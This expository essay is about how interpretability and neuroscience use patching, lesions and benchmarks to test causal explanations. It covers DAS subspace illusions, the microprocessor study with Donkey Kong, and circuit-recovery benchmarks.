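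### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A changed output can also mislead, most clearly when researchers patch only one direction in a layer's activations. They often find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching along it produces the output they want.

Suppose a layer has two activations, p and q, and the next layer reads only q. The value of p is 1 on one kind of input and −1 on the other, and q is 0 on both. The layer therefore doesn't pass on the difference between the inputs, and copying both activations from one run into the other leaves the output at 0. But patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from a run with activations (1, 0) into a run with activations (−1, 0), changes the output from 0 to 1. The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched activations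 are (0, 1). The patch has turned a difference in p, which has no effect on the output here, into a change in q, which normally doesn't vary.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and others, calls a direction like p "disconnected" and one like q "dormant". In one language-model experiment, patching a single direction in an MLP layer had an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole layer had an effect of −8%. Makelov and others conclude that such a patch can create the illusion that a direction carries a concept for the network.

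Wu and others replied in 2024 that even good explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases Makelov and others had found were artefacts of how they trained and tested their directions. The arithmetic of the example is not in doubt, but Wu and others disputed how often successful patches depend on such illusions in practice.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally why patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, the diagonal (1, 1) contributes +1 and the perpendicular diagonal (1, −1) contributes −1, so patching the whole layer has an effect of 0. A part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the activation pushes the output back,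 and a method that rewards larger effects will tend to select such parts. One published direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole layer scored 100%. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of rewarding it for larger effects. Since a larger effect doesn't prove that a learned direction is better, it is useful to compare the direction with a patch of the whole activation, which takes little compute.

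The diagonal patch also gave q a value it never has on normal inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, push activations outside their normal range. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. To show how it can matter, they built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Normal class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit. When they added the average difference between the classes to the activations for a class-B input, the network switched to class A. The steering worked only because it activated the third unit, which is silent on every normal input of either class.

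In a large network, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions rely on hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts before any intervention, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on the altered models relied mainly on the easily detectable pathways for 81 to 100% of its successes. Simple measures of how far an intervention had moved the activations were worse than chance at identifying these cases. Holding later neurons within their normal range and measuring how much of the effect remained worked better.

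Liu and Chen deliberately made their hidden pathway strong, so these figures show what an optimiser does when such a pathway exists. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal. These results support Wu and others' view of how common the problem is, but not decisively, because the test often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

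### Several explanations for the same results

Even if every intervention stays within the normal range, the results may fit more than one explanation. One example is a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Its hidden unit u is 1 if at least one bit is 1, its hidden unit w is 1 if both are, and the network outputs 1 if u − w is above 0.5. One explanation is that the hidden layer holds two intermediate results, "at least one" and "both", which the last step combines. If we patch u and w separately between runs, every output matches this explanation's prediction. Another explanation is that the hidden layer already holds the answer, along the direction in which u rises and w falls, and the last step only reads it. If we patch along that direction, every output again matches the prediction. The two explanations differ on which step computes the answer, but both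 pass their own causal tests perfectly.

Larger searches have found the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite an exhaustive study of toy networks, also from 2025, in which several incompatible explanations passed the tests, even for networks with random weights. They call such explanations non-identifiable, meaning that researchers can't single one out from the available evidence. Sutter and others (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm by using a very flexible, non-linear map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. As with probes, the more flexible the map, the less we learn about the network from its success. The proof doesn't cover the linear maps that researchers mostly use, but the example with u and w shows that linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either.

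More varied evidence can narrow the range of possible explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the case for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. An explanation that fits one kind of patch by accident is less likely to pass all four tests.

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to match claims to evidence more systematically. They take a model's refusals as an example, and argue that observations can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, while interventions can show that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. Neither shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or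 that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Successful steering shows that a direction gives control over a behaviour, but the direction may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model doesn't normally take.

They also argue that patching cannot establish necessity, because necessity is a claim about what the network would have done on a particular input without the component. This seems too strict for claims about the network's own parts. A researcher can rerun the same input with the component ablated and get an exact answer for a stated replacement value. The objection is stronger for claims about human concepts such as honesty, because rerunning the network can't show that the intervention changed only honesty.

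In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

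## The microprocessor study and the gap between causal effects and understanding

Such claims are hard to check because nobody has a complete account of how a large network or a brain works, but engineers do have one for a microprocessor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's standard methods to a simulated chip from the early days of video games and compared the results with what engineers know about it. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that they wanted to avoid a circular problem, in which neuroscientists need suitable data to test their methods of analysis but can't tell whether data will be useful until they have tested the methods.

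A 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik inspired the study. Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. They would learn which parts a radio needs, but Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could repair a broken one. He also wanted biologists to adopt a formal language so that their claims would make clear predictions. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) makes the same demand of neuroscience and cites the microprocessor study in support.

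### A chip that engineers understand

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. An earlier project had stripped the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon, and mapped 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. Each transistor is a switch that is either on or off. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate every transistor and wire while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They ran ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal.

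Jonas and Kording could also say what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, small stores inside the chip. Adders do this in binary, one column at a time. Each adder takes two bits and a carry from the previous column, outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and passes on a carry if at least two are. An adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead researchers towards this description.

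### What the recordings suggested

Jonas and Kording first measured the transistors' tuning. They counted a "spike" whenever a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. However, Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they presented as examples had a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

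Next they averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as a local field potential sums the activity around an electrode, and tested these averages for Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the past of both signals predicts the second's future better than the second's past alone. The method correctly identified the instruction decoder's effect on the chip's status bits and the registers' effect on the accumulator, the register that holds results. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

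Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a weighted sum of six patterns. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. In a brain, such a match would usually count as evidence that the variable matters. Here the signals were real and important, but finding them did not explain how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording also had help that a neuroscientist would lack. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, and they could compare the patterns with a list of 25 known signals.

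### What the lesions suggested

Jonas and Kording then intervened, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so there is a small error somewhere.)

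For 186 transistors, the lesion stopped only one of the three games. Jonas and Kording describe this finding as "grossly misleading" if it is taken to show that some of them are "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which any program can use. Suppose that forcing a transistor on holds the carry from the lowest column of an adder at 0. The adder still gets 1 + 2 right, since that sum needs no carry, but it makes 1 + 1 equal 0. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame, the lesion stops only *Donkey Kong*, even though a fourth game might need the carry too.

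The causal findings were true. In the simulation, forcing these transistors on stopped one game and left the other two running. The error is to infer a transistor's purpose from its effects. The study is therefore a poor argument for simply replacing recordings with interventions, because an experimenter who had done only the lesions would also have misunderstood the chip, perhaps with more confidence.

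The causal findings are also narrower than they look. Jonas and Kording write of "removing" transistors, but a transistor stuck on can hold a wire at the wrong voltage. A failure shows that the game cannot run with this fault, which is slightly weaker evidence than showing that it needs the transistor. The 1,565 harmless lesions were shown to be harmless only up to the first frame of three games.

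Jonas and Kording mainly attribute the lesions' uninformative results to the behaviours they tested. Starting a game takes many kinds of operation at once, so a failure is weak evidence of which one broke. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, they argue, the lesions would have been more informative. They also think a better theory would have helped, since someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. This is an important limit on what the study shows about interventions, because the lesions were a blind search through the parts and tested no hypothesis about any of them. The MT experimenters, by contrast, had predicted which way their current would shift the monkeys' choices.

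### Is the comparison fair?

The paper divided neuroscientists even before it was published. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains evolved instead of being designed. They vary in their responses, have many backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a processor can run any program on the same hardware.

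Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences and warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can record or change any part of it. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to do better on a brain.

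That answers the complaint about complexity, but it doesn't fully answer Sejnowski's point about software. No transistor could be specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the game is a program in memory and the chip's wiring is the same for every program. But a brain's wiring changes with learning, so a group of neurons could become specialised for one task. The study shows that inferring a specialised part from a selective deficit can fail, but not how often it fails in brains.

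On the straw man objection, Jonas and Kording themselves say that they tested a "naïve use" of the methods. They defend the choice by saying that graduate students learn these methods, and they allow that newer ones might reveal more. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that the paper put into words what most thoughtful neuroscientists already believed. If he is right, the criticism applied to real research, at least in the sense that many published studies relied on the same steps.

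### Later experiments with better perturbations

Kording later ran a more precise experiment on the same chip. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) perturbed transistors at chosen moments and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle, long before a game could fail. The effects depended heavily on timing. Perturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier ones. The original lesions lasted for the whole start-up, so their results combined the effects from all such moments.

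Wang and Kording then used the perturbation results as ground truth to test how well methods that use only recordings could recover them. This is difficult because causal links are rare. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had one. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores roughly the share of causal pairs, correlation and Granger causality both averaged 0.13 for *Donkey Kong*. A neural network trained on other transistors' perturbation results averaged 0.48. Recordings therefore became much more informative, but only after perturbations had provided examples to learn from. Even a perfect score would show only which transistors affect which, without identifying registers or adders.

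Another follow-up, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022), examined the practice of lesioning one part at a time. It used a small network that had evolved to play *Space Invaders* and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Removing the whole neuron was therefore less harmful than removing just that one connection.

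They therefore silenced many combinations of units and computed each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of units still working before unit i joins them, v is the network's score, and the average runs over the possible orders in which the units could join. If two units back each other up, and the score is 1 when at least one of them works, single lesions make both look useless. In the Shapley calculation, whichever unit joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets a value of ½. Neuron 0 was the most important unit in the network by this measure. But a Shapley value only measures how much a unit contributes, so to learn what neuron 0 did, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine its connections. They found that its inhibition of itself and of another unit mattered most.

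### Testing methods on networks with known circuits

Jonas and Kording advised testing methods on man-made systems with known workings before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they train a network to contain a known circuit (a set of components and connections that performs a task) and check whether a method can find it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, did this with a transformer that completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Each method ranked the network's connections by importance. The score is the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

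| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best approximation of patching | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 |

Exact patching, the most direct causal test, did worse than chance, while a method that only compares activations did fairly well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered because it is slow, so they could run it on fewer examples, and because testing connections separately may not predict what happens when several are removed together. The second reason can't explain the whole gap, because the approximations also treat connections separately and scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The test used only one trained network, so the result is weak evidence against patching in general. It is better evidence that researchers need tests on networks with known circuits,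 because exact patching ranked first on the same task in GPT-2. Nobody built GPT-2's circuit, so the benchmark could only measure how well the chosen connections reproduced the model's behaviour.

Methods have improved since, at least on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 16 small transformers with known circuits, 72 to 81% of the errors made by three methods were missed connections rather than wrongly included ones.

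Intervention has also had a clear success. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that had learned the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. Theory predicted that ten of its parameters would be enough, and all but one of the methods tested picked out exactly those ten from 18,240 connections. The ten alone performed slightly better than the full network, with an error of 0.05, and removing them raised the error to about 21,871. But the researchers already had a theory of the right answer, which Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist lacked.

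For language models, the "known" circuit is usually one that earlier researchers found by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares automatic methods with the 15 attention heads that Wang and others identified in GPT-2 small. Three methods fully restored the behaviour in a patching test but found only nine or ten of the 15 heads. When everything outside their circuits was set to zero, their scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.88. Either the methods missed part of the mechanism or the circuit found by hand is not the only good one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) allows for the second possibility by testing the published circuits alongside the new ones instead of assuming the published ones are better.

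Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, has a more basic objection to testing methods on systems that are already understood. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them, and systems simple enough to know fully may favour methods that find only simple mechanisms. The clock signal in the microprocessor study illustrates the first risk. Lindsay would rather test neuroscience's tools on trained artificial networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does and whose algorithms nobody knows in advance. A tool counts as successful if the hypothesis it suggests holds up in further experiments. This test is sensible, but it depends on choosing those experiments well. Repeating the study with the same three games would never disprove the hypothesis of a "*Donkey Kong* transistor",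 but trying another program that used the same arithmetic would.

### What it would mean to understand a network

Jonas and Kording could say what understanding the chip meant because engineers had already divided it into parts with simple jobs. A trained network may not divide into such parts. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Its programmers understand every line and can inspect all of the millions of weights it has after training, but they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

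For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording think object recognition is more like Go, because most of the information a network needs comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often carry them. A description that worked would have to include all such facts, so it couldn't be short. They therefore suggest that neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn, because the rules for development and learning may be compact even if the resulting brain isn't.

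The argument is persuasive about a complete description of what a network knows, but understanding doesn't require one. An engineer can understand the 6502 microprocessor without knowing the code of every game it runs. A network might likewise reuse some compact operations across much incompressible knowledge, and the ten-parameter Bellman-Ford circuit shows that a network can contain a compact mechanism when its task has one. Lindsay also thinks some description shorter than a list of all the weights must exist. We don't yet know whether large language models can be divided as neatly as a chip, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that understanding may eventually be possible.

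In The Transmitter's *Trading places* (2026), Samuel Gershman, who studies learning and decision-making at Harvard, describes neuroscience and machine learning as exchanging aims. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict neural activity, while machine-learning researchers look for causal explanations with tools much like those of neuroscience. Gershman doesn't think prediction can replace explanation. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, can cause headaches, so headaches might help to predict which patients improve. But treating the headaches with a painkiller doesn't change the improvement. A causal relation still gives correct predictions after such an intervention, so researchers have to manipulate the system to find out which relations are causal.

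Gershman is nearly as doubtful about the tools that machine learning has borrowed, because they can require exponentially many interventions in the worst case and may attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. The Bellman-Ford circuit suggests that the worst case may not be typical. But Gershman thinks these problems should worry neuroscientists too, and that they keep using the same tools largely because nobody has devised better ones.
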